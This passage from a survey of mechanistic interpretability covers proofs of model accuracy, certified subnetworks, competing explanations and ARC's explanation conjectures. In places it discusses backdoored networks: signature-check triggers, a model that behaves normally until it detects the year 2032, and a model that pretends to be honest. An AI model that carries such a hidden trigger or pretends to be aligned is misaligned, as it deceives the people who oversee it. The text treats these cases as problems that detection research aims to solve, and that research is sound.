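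Some of the hardness clearly remains. If the heuristic functions are just the input bits, finding the smallest top-level circuit that fits a set of examples is ordinary proper learning. Even a very small circuit can be hard to find from examples alone. Nine gates are enough to compute the parity of ten heuristic functions out of 1,000, but there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose the ten. Some methods are faster than trying every choice, but theorists conjecture that for any method, the number of steps needed to learn such a parity from noisy examples is a power of 1,000 whose exponent grows in proportion to the number of functions in the parity.

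Access to the network's internals makes a large difference here. Suppose researchers can locate the outputs of the 1,000 heuristic functions and set them by hand. The procedure for k-juntas that Boix-Adserà describes would then find the ten that matter in a few thousand runs, and another 1,024 runs would give the top-level circuit's output for every combination of their values. Even a trigger that required all ten to take particular values would appear about once in 1,024 random settings. Superposition could make the outputs hard to locate, but once researchers have located them, these runs would reveal any backdoor in a circuit this small.

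A heuristic function may be large enough to contain a signature check. Whether the hardness results still hold therefore depends on what heuristic functions are allowed to compute, and AISI's description sets no limit on this. If each were a function that gradient descent could learn from ordinary examples, training would be unlikely to produce a secret signature check by accident, but someone who controlled the weights could still insert one.

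## Explanations proved faithful in small trained networks

General theorems do not settle whether a particular trained network has a short, faithful explanation, but for a few small networks, researchers have found an explanation and proved how well it accounts for the network's behaviour. Such a proof covers every input in its stated range, including untested ones, but applies only to the network whose weights it uses.

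### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head, no multilayer perceptron and about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 networks from different random starts, and these averaged 99.92% accuracy across all 16.8 million possible inputs.

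For each network, they wanted a theorem of the form "this network is right on at least a fraction b of all inputs". The proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain procedure, applied to any network of this design, never returns a number above the network's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that procedure on the network's weights. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the procedure.

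Two proofs require no understanding of the network. Brute force runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 operations (140 trillion). An empty proof takes no operations and guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%. A good explanation should allow a proof of a high lower bound on accuracy with far fewer operations than brute force. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that this method can score the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation however researchers obtained it. It measures simplicity by the work needed to check the explanation, instead of counting entities or bits.

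The attention head in these networks gives larger numbers more weight, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. On the input 50, 47, 47, 47, the head puts roughly 93% of its weight on the 50. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the network usually outputs the largest number. The order of the numbers has little effect on the output.

The first of the shorter proofs uses only part of this explanation. Because the head takes a weighted average, the network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs. These keep the largest number and the last number and fill the other places using at most one further value from the original. For 50, 20, 31, 7, they include 50, 20, 20, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. The proof therefore covers combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it can reuse products of the weight matrices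 across cases. It takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

Even shorter proofs cannot consider three numbers together, so they bound different parts of the computation separately and add up the worst cases. This step requires the rest of the explanation. For example, the network gives almost no weight to numbers far below the largest, so a proof can treat them all as the most harmful one without loosening the bound much.

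| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a one-direction approximation of the attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| The same, with the cheapest bound on the approximation's error | 2^21 | 31.6% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs consistently gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

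The computation saved over brute force grows with the length of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The proof based on combinations of three numbers takes under two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

Testing a network on a few thousand random inputs would give a closer estimate of its accuracy than such a proof, and in less time. The proofs are more useful as a test of understanding, and by one measure the understanding here is modest. Gross and colleagues count how many free parameters would still be needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions were exactly true. Brute force leaves about a billion, and the best of the short proofs leaves about 4,000, which is half the number of weights in the network.

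The length of a proof also reflects only the computation needed to check an explanation. The researchers found the mechanism by examining one network and designed the proof strategies by hand, and the operation counts don't include that work. The strategies then worked on the other 150 networks without a new search.

### Why small errors weaken the bound

Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so it guarantees only that the total is at least −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. Without that step, the guarantee in the third row of the table falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

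The step works only when someone knows which effects cancel. Much of what an explanation leaves out looks like noise, with no known pattern. A hundred unrelated errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof must allow for a total of 1 unless it can show that they partly cancel.

This happened with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices together. The product's main component is about 620 times as large as the next, so replacing the product with that component introduces little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. One alternative is to estimate how the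 errors combine, which gives up certainty.

Gross and colleagues could not compress the part of the network that copies numbers to the output. It has to pass 64 different numbers through vectors with only 32 coordinates, and they did not understand how the weights do this. They could bound its behaviour only by multiplying out the matrices in full.

### Extensions to other tasks and a small language model

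Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to choose between competing explanations. Their main networks have one hidden layer. Each network takes two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and outputs the result of doing one after the other. Earlier researchers had explained such networks in two different ways, and Wu and colleagues found further structure in the weights that accounts for both sets of observations. Each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors, and every rearrangement only shuffles the vectors within that set.

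Their proof first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of its symmetry, this network scores the correct answer above every wrong answer by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, so one run is enough to check it. The procedure then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones. Wherever that distance is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right too.

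The procedure took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks but gave a bound of 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with failed guarantees departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as leaving out some of the required pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without these departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

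One of the earlier explanations, based on subsets of the group called cosets, gave a bound of 0% for every network. The evidence for it had come from interventions on the network's internal values. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. A tight bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than those interventions were. A poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a better proof based on the same explanation might give a tighter bound.

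Multilayer perceptrons are harder to compress because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input separately. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one with 512 neurons in a transformer that adds numbers modulo 59. Earlier work had described this layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral by adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle.

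This explanation let Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error for all inputs at once, in time proportional to the number of weights. For the network's four main frequencies, the proved bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the true errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. A bound of 1 or more would be worthless. The bounds are loose partly because rectangles that are too wide in one place make up for gaps nearby, and the researchers had no quick way to account for this.

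The most ambitious extension is to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features. The proof bounds the error one layer at a time. The error after a layer is at most the error before it, multiplied by the most that layer can magnify a difference, plus any new error the layer adds. If each of four layers could magnify differences tenfold, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 100.

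The resulting bounds are worthless for the whole model, but not within a single multilayer perceptron. A major source of error is that the proof follows only the strongest feature at each neuron, although several features influence it. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on the influence of the other features. With this penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the crosscoder recovered in the middle of the model, compared with 10% without it. So researchers can train an explanation to be easier to verify, although a strong penalty makes it a less accurate description of the model.

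### Certifying a subnetwork over a continuous range

Other researchers prove that a subnetwork's outputs stay close to those of the full network, without having to understand what either computes. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Hadad, Katz and Bassan do this with neural network verifiers. These programs take a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and try to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range. They usually do so by calculating upper and lower limits on the possible outputs.

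A verifier normally examines one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and the subnetwork into a single network with shared inputs. The verifier then checks whether the two sets of outputs can differ by more than a chosen tolerance on any of the infinitely many images within a small distance of some given images. A second version certifies interventions by keeping the image fixed and letting the neurons outside the subnetwork take any values they could have on any image in a given range.

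The search is greedy and removes each component in turn if the verifier can certify what remains. Neurons that cancel each other's effects can make such a search fail, but Hadad and colleagues prove that it finds a minimal subnetwork if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful subnetwork never makes it unfaithful. Bassan and colleagues' algorithm relies on the same property.

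Faithfulness becomes monotonic if the subnetwork must pass both the input and intervention tests and the range of interventions is wide enough. A subnetwork that passes gives nearly the right output whatever permitted values the other neurons take. Adding one of those neurons only fixes it at a value the tests already covered, so the subnetwork still passes. The proof requires that any mixture of permitted values is also permitted, even if no single image produces that mixture. This demanding condition may force the subnetwork to include components that matter only under unrealistic interventions.

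To find out how much larger a minimal subnetwork is than the smallest one, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components that no faithful subnetwork can leave out entirely. If {A} and {B, C} are blocking sets, every faithful subnetwork contains A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two components. In some runs, the greedy search found a subnetwork whose size equaled a lower bound of this kind, which proves that it was the smallest possible. Finding the smallest subnetwork is NP-hard in general, but these networks were evidently not hard cases.

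They tested the method on image classifiers from standard verification benchmarks, using 100 batches for each. The components were neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters (units that detect a local pattern anywhere in an image) for the other networks. The table compares certifying nearby inputs with the usual method of testing samples.

| Images | Components, by sampling | Share of those that hold on the whole range | Components, certified | Time to certify |
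|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second in every case, so certification was thousands of times slower. The certified subnetworks were only slightly larger, which suggests that fragile subnetworks result mostly from weak testing and that robust ones of similar size usually exist. Certifying interventions took up to 90 minutes and, for the photographs, required about 66 filters.

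Verification does not yet scale to the largest modern networks. The guarantee also covers only inputs near the chosen images, and someone still has to interpret a certified set of 19 filters before it explains anything.

### How many valid explanations one network has

Proving an explanation faithful does not rule out others that are equally faithful. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives by listing every candidate explanation of very small networks. One network computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1.

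They first looked for subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly, and found 85. They then counted the ways to interpret each subnetwork's neurons as steps in a logical calculation, and found an average of about 536. That makes roughly 45,000 valid explanations of a function that a single logic gate can compute. They also started with algorithms and looked for places in the network that carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including different algorithms and different locations for the same algorithm. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, and in an experiment with handwritten digits they found 3,209 valid subnetworks.

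Some of these explanations may differ only slightly, since two count as different if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Others describe different algorithms. XOR can be computed as "x1 OR x2, but not both" or as "x1 without x2, OR x2 without x1", which have different intermediate steps. Requiring the smallest subnetwork would not always leave a single explanation. When x2 always equals x3, for example, the toy network has two smallest subnetworks, one for each AND gate.

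These counts are exhaustive, so these networks have no unique explanation under the usual standards, even strict causal ones. Any explanation that makes the right predictions is enough for predicting or controlling a network, but finding out which algorithm it really runs requires stricter standards, and Méloux and colleagues leave open what these should be.

Later studies have looked for the same problem in language models, where nobody can list every explanation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 subnetworks from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All the subnetworks perform the same copying task, but the researchers found some using common words and others using rare words. The subnetworks had different connections, yet those found with one kind of word generally worked on the others too. In all but the smallest model,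 a core of connections shared across most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the subnetworks' performance. This suggests that many of the competing explanations are variants of one mechanism.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method instead of the words and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Mahale searched GPT-2 for the subnetwork behind a single task, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published work, of which 7,561 produced a usable result. The median pair of subnetworks shared only 4% of their connections, and their behaviour agreed hardly more often than chance. When Mahale turned each result into a short statement of the kind a regulator might request, 48% of the statements attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late layers.

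The two results are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed. Many of Mahale's subnetworks may also be poor explanations, since just over half came from a scoring rule that rejected almost no candidates, while the other three rules rejected between 63% and 78%. The disagreement is therefore better evidence of how unreliable current search methods are than of how many valid explanations GPT-2 has.

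An exhaustive count is possible in a language model if there are few enough candidates. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons for each two-step question in a set, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Setting the neurons to the values they have on the first step alone often made the model give that step's answer, "France" in this example. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its original answer. Because the test covers only 12 selected neurons and one kind of change, the results can show that several sets of neurons have the same effect, but not how many explanations there are of how the model answers.

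## The conjecture that explaining a network costs little more than training it

People worked out the explanations behind these proofs by hand, which nobody could do for a network with a trillion weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, hopes to automate the work. Its central conjecture is that an algorithm can build an explanation of a network while the network trains, using about as much computation as the training.

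### Explanations for an algorithm to use

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. The explanation is used only by an algorithm that estimates the network's average behaviour, such as how often its output would be catastrophic.

Sampling often fails to detect rare behaviour. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Or suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10^−18, and finding one example by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply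 the results.

The estimator assumes quantities are independent unless the explanation includes a reason they are not. In the toy network (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3), each AND gate outputs 1 on a quarter of inputs. If the two gates were independent, their OR would output 1 on 7/16 of inputs, but the true figure is 3/8 because both gates read x1. An explanation that records this shared input lets the estimator correct its answer. ARC calls such arguments heuristic because they can be wrong. Unlike the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, a heuristic estimate does not have to allow for the worst way unexplained errors could add up.

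If the explanation doesn't have to be short, several obstacles described earlier disappear. Nobody has to find the smallest circuit or assume that people can understand what the network does, and memorised facts fit within the size limit. The network's own trace also fits, but it is useless because the estimator already has the weights. The explanation has to supply whatever the estimator needs, beyond the weights, to predict averages efficiently.

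Such an explanation would not satisfy everyone who wants to understand a network. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, discusses a chess-playing network in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026). An explanation should let someone estimate how often the network beats a given opponent, using less computation than playing the games, but it would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a person.

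### Searching for the explanation during training

Christiano set out the argument for the conjecture in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022). If researchers can formally define an explanation and a way to check it, finding one becomes a search problem with a computable score, much like training.

If an explanation never needs more parameters than the network, a blind search through explanations would take no longer than a blind search through every setting of the network's weights. Real training instead changes the weights in many small steps, so the argument has to hold at each step. If an explanation was good before a step, an equally small change to it must be enough to keep it good afterward. Christiano thought an argument for this kind of local search could very plausibly be extended to gradient descent.

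A small explanation may still be hard to find. Gradient descent, for example, cannot find a large secret parity, even though the parity has a very short description. A search for explanations could fail in the same way, even when training the network succeeds.

The assumption about size is also false in general, as Christiano shows with the Game of Life. In this simulation, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the simulation might require describing a pattern of 250 cells, which would make the explanation longer than the rules.

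An explanation may still take little computation to find. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid and can cause correlations between cells. They can cause a large correlation only if they often emerge from a random starting grid. A search of random patches of cells that uses as much computation as the simulation will therefore find gliders about as quickly as the simulation produces them. Patterns too rare for such a search to find would explain little.

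Christiano conjectured that the compute needed to find an explanation is bounded by the compute needed to find the network and run it. He described this as plausible, with no clear counterexample so far, and called it the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

### Whether the explanations exist

A search for explanations can succeed only if they exist. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its confidence that they do on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns a special case of this idea into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate's operation can be undone.

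Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. Suppose C were a random rearrangement of all strings of 3n bits. Each of the 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros would have a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that also does, so the chance that none does would be about e^(−2^n), which for n = 10 is about 10^−445. But a circuit that flips every bit obviously has the property, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

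The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that some polynomial-time algorithm V, given a circuit C and an advice string π, meets two conditions:

- For every C with the property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

The advice string serves as the explanation. Unlike a proof checker, V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as they make up at most 1% of random circuits. Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

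ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could succeed on that version without advice by testing a few random inputs. Testing doesn't help with the final version because, when n is 100, only about one relevant input in 2^100 would show that a random circuit lacks the property.

The conjecture concerns only whether π exists and whether V can check it. As with the solution to an NP problem, π might be easy to check but infeasible to find. A proof of the conjecture would therefore leave open whether explaining a network takes about as much computation as training it. If the conjecture were refuted, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, though researchers might still find a convincing V. *Amplifying the Computational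 No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts the underlying principle. One of his examples is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi reported in 2025 that he and his colleagues had found no simple argument for it. If ARC's principle is right, the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that nobody has found.

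### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more measurable goal, which is to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computation. Let M be a network architecture with weights θ that takes two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. The task is to estimate the average output over random x for a given c. The matching sampling principle is that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ with which G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε:

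- G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random c, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output over x. Averaging 1/ε² random samples gives the same error.
- G is "mechanistic".

Here π is the advice string. The context prevents it from simply containing the answer, as it could if there were only one average to estimate. A string about as long as the weights is too short to contain the answers for a large number of possible contexts, so π has to contain something more general.

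"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but roughly it means that G deduces its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical. Suppose G starts with an estimate of 0 and no useful explanation, then finds that the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Its estimate of the average over all 2^n inputs should then be 100/2^n, whereas sampling would give 1. G should estimate 1 only if it has an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

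As an example of what the advice might contain, suppose a circuit on 100 bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple estimate gives 50%. Running the circuit on about 10,000 random inputs can detect this difference. If the circuit depends only on its first 10 bits, the difference may be an accident with no further explanation. The advice then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G can check all 1,024 combinations of the first 10.

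If G has time for only 512 of those runs, it can do little better than sampling, so the general principle is only that G can match sampling. This weaker requirement is also compatible with the hardness of satisfiability. Sampling cannot distinguish a circuit that always outputs 0 from one that outputs 1 on a single input out of 2^100, so G doesn't have to either. ARC expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks because they have so much structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

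A second version of the principle, called "train and explain", also limits the time spent finding the explanation. For every training algorithm T that turns a random seed into weights, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation, in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The accuracy requirement then applies on average over seeds. If E took as long as T, training and explaining the network would take twice as long as training alone, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding catastrophe.

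Access to the seed makes E's task easier than explaining a finished network. Suppose T writes a short program and then obfuscates it. There may be no fast way to recover the program from the result, but E can depend on T and repeat its steps, so it can output the original program. The hardness results for obfuscated circuits therefore do not refute this version of the conjecture, but they suggest that explaining a network after training could be much harder than explaining it during training. Matolcsi points out that AI companies might continue to train an old base model instead of starting a new one. ARC would then have missed most of the training, which he thinks could be fatal to the plan.

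ARC also accepts that G may have to use the advice without checking it. If T tried many networks and kept one whose average output was unusual by chance, E could include this fact in the advice but might have no short proof of it. Requiring G to check such advice could multiply its running time by the number of parameters.

### Estimates for wide random networks

The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with n neurons in every layer. They estimated the average output over inputs with independent, normally distributed coordinates, without running the network on any input.

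Their method calculates how the distribution of values changes from one layer to the next. Suppose a neuron in the first layer multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. The sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so after the ReLU its average is 5/√(2π), or about 2. In later layers the calculation is approximate, because neurons that share inputs are correlated and the ReLU's outputs don't follow a bell curve.

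The method tracks quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. At each layer, the method uses the weights to update the cumulants and approximates the effect of the ReLU with polynomials. It ignores most cumulants above some order K. Ignoring them works in wide random networks because each neuron adds up many weakly related values, so the sums approximately follow a bell curve.

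Some of the ignored terms matter. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible in a wide network, but a neuron's variance does not shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate more carefully the terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, and for odd K they also track one extra total. Without these corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

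For a fixed number of layers of width n, Wu and colleagues prove that the method reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof requires ε² to be at most about 1/n² and covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU. It implies that the method beats sampling in any sufficiently wide network of a given depth, but it doesn't establish how wide the network must be. They conjecture that, relative to the variance of the output, the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, where the constant depends on K. If so, the width would have to grow at least in proportion to the depth to keep the error small.

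In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions matched sampling's error with about a thousandth of the computation when the networks had two hidden layers, and with between a tenth and a hundredth when they had four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the programs often took longer than sampling in practice, because nobody had seriously optimised them for the hardware.

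The advantage was larger for rare events. In one test, the final output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

Random weights have no learned structure, so the estimator in these experiments received no advice and nobody had to search for an explanation. The result supports the claim that estimates based on weights can beat sampling, but the experiments did not test whether explanations of trained networks take little compute to find. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still unsolved, would be to update the advice after each step of training.

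### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to improve on these methods in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants submitted programs that used a limited number of operations to estimate the average output of each final-layer neuron in random ReLU networks. They could use any method, including sampling.

In Phase 1, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the compute budget allowed about 65,000 runs of each network. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. One entry, described in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, paired each random input with its negative and adjusted the set so that its averages and covariances exactly matched those of the input distribution. The covariance adjustment cut the squared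 error by a factor of 2.1 and took almost no extra computation.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey, also covers the analytic methods. One of the most successful tracked a compressed summary of the fourth-order cumulants. Its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method, but still 7.9 times that of sampling with carefully spaced inputs. It used only about half a billion operations of a budget of 272 billion, but could not easily use the rest to improve its accuracy.

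Sampling also seems to be approaching a limit. Another participant proved that, in an idealised version of these networks with infinite width, no fixed set of about 66,000 non-negatively weighted inputs can do more than about 0.02% better than the best known design. Larger improvements have to come from runs that take less compute or from using the network's weights. One entry reduced its error by 17.6% by combining a well-spaced sample with an analytic correction calculated partway through the network.

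The organisers made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where Wu and colleagues beat sampling. One Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), added 75% of an analytic estimate to 25% of a sampling estimate, and its error was about 25% lower than its baseline's. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. Even a decisive win for analytic methods in Phase 2 would apply only to random networks.

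### Progress on trained networks

Training can create structure that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose two neurons each independently output +1 or −1 at random, and a third outputs their product. Each output averages 0 and every pair is uncorrelated, so the averages and covariances match those of three independent neurons. But the product of all three outputs is always 1. A layer with 1,000 neurons contains 166 million groups of three, and ARC hopes that advice learned during training can identify the few that matter.

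ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. The network's output before its final activation function is close to a polynomial in the inputs, and the advice string has room for the coefficients that the estimator needs. ARC believes that an algorithm can learn these coefficients alongside gradient descent. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from them. When ARC described this work in 2025, it could compute the sum by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

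For the general case, one idea is to use a compressed version of the weights as the advice. If that version has no structure left to compress, methods designed for random networks might work on it. Finding it would again require a search for a short description, but the whole training process could guide the search. ARC has said it is unclear whether there is enough time during training to find the compression. It also no longer thinks the idea works quite as first stated, because a network might, for example, begin by computing a one-way function of its own weights. The structure that matters could then be in the function's output instead of the weights.

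Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He said that explaining the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, would be a huge milestone. A commenter replied that their tool had calculated the accuracy of several of these networks from their weights, including one with 432 parameters. The tool's code is private. Even if the claim is correct, calculating a finished network's accuracy would not show that an algorithm can find the explanation during training.

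### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi's main objection concerns networks trained on real-world data. GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words often occur together in its training data. They do so for reasons in American politics that no one could recover by analyzing the network, so anyone explaining the network must take some facts as given. But if they can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, they can't use the explanation to tell an honest model from one that is pretending. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts can be taken as given.

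He also asked how the search would select what to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects these facts. By most standards, an explanation that derived both from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. A search that rewarded better explanations in this sense could use all its computation rediscovering physics that the model never learned, and never reach the parts of the model that might be deceptive. Finding the explanation could then take far more computation than training the model.

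In reply, Christiano said in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to accept facts as given only when they concern an unknown source of data. For example, if a chess network wins less often after losing its queen, the estimator should be able to derive this from the rules of chess and the workings of both players. For real-world data, the method would learn the simplest facts that account for the model's performance, such as "Obama follows Barack". It would not adopt "this model always behaves well" as an assumption, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself.

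He also thinks the search no longer has to involve choosing what to explain. ARC now wants a single explanation that has roughly as many parameters as the network and helps answer typical questions about it. The explanation would cover the structure the network learned, while the estimator would work out unstructured details as it ran longer on a particular question. A very specific question might need its own additional advice.

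These replies make the goal clearer, but Christiano acknowledges that they also make the plan look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. The method for separating facts about the data from the workings of the model is untested, and ARC does not plan to focus on it until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings. Another ARC researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method for alignment can avoid the problem.

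### The odds that ARC's director gives

Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he puts its chances at "less than 50-50". His main reason for optimism is that mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. This is only indirect evidence about phenomena that gradient descent finds in networks with trillions of weights.

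He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, to extend the method to networks trained on real-world data, and to produce estimates good enough for answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. Matolcsi thinks the ambitious plan has about zero chance of working, and recalls that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. Christiano expects that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

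## What explanations of language models have cost and covered

No one has explained a whole language model, which makes ARC's conjecture harder to assess. But several groups have explained parts of language models and measured how large and faithful the explanations were and how much computation it took to find them.

### Searching a finished model for a subnetwork

Automated subnetwork search treats a transformer as a graph. In *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), each attention head and each multilayer perceptron is a node, and an edge joins each node to every later one that receives its output. GPT-2 has 2,041 of these edges, and the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B has 43,993.

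The researcher defines a behaviour by pairs of prompts. In indirect object identification, the first prompt might be "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave a key to", which should continue with "Anna". The second prompt replaces the second "Tom" with a third name, so "Anna" is no longer the expected continuation. Removing an edge means replacing its value on the first prompt with its value on the second, as in an interchange intervention. A subnetwork is faithful if the model still completes the first prompt correctly when every edge outside the subnetwork is removed.

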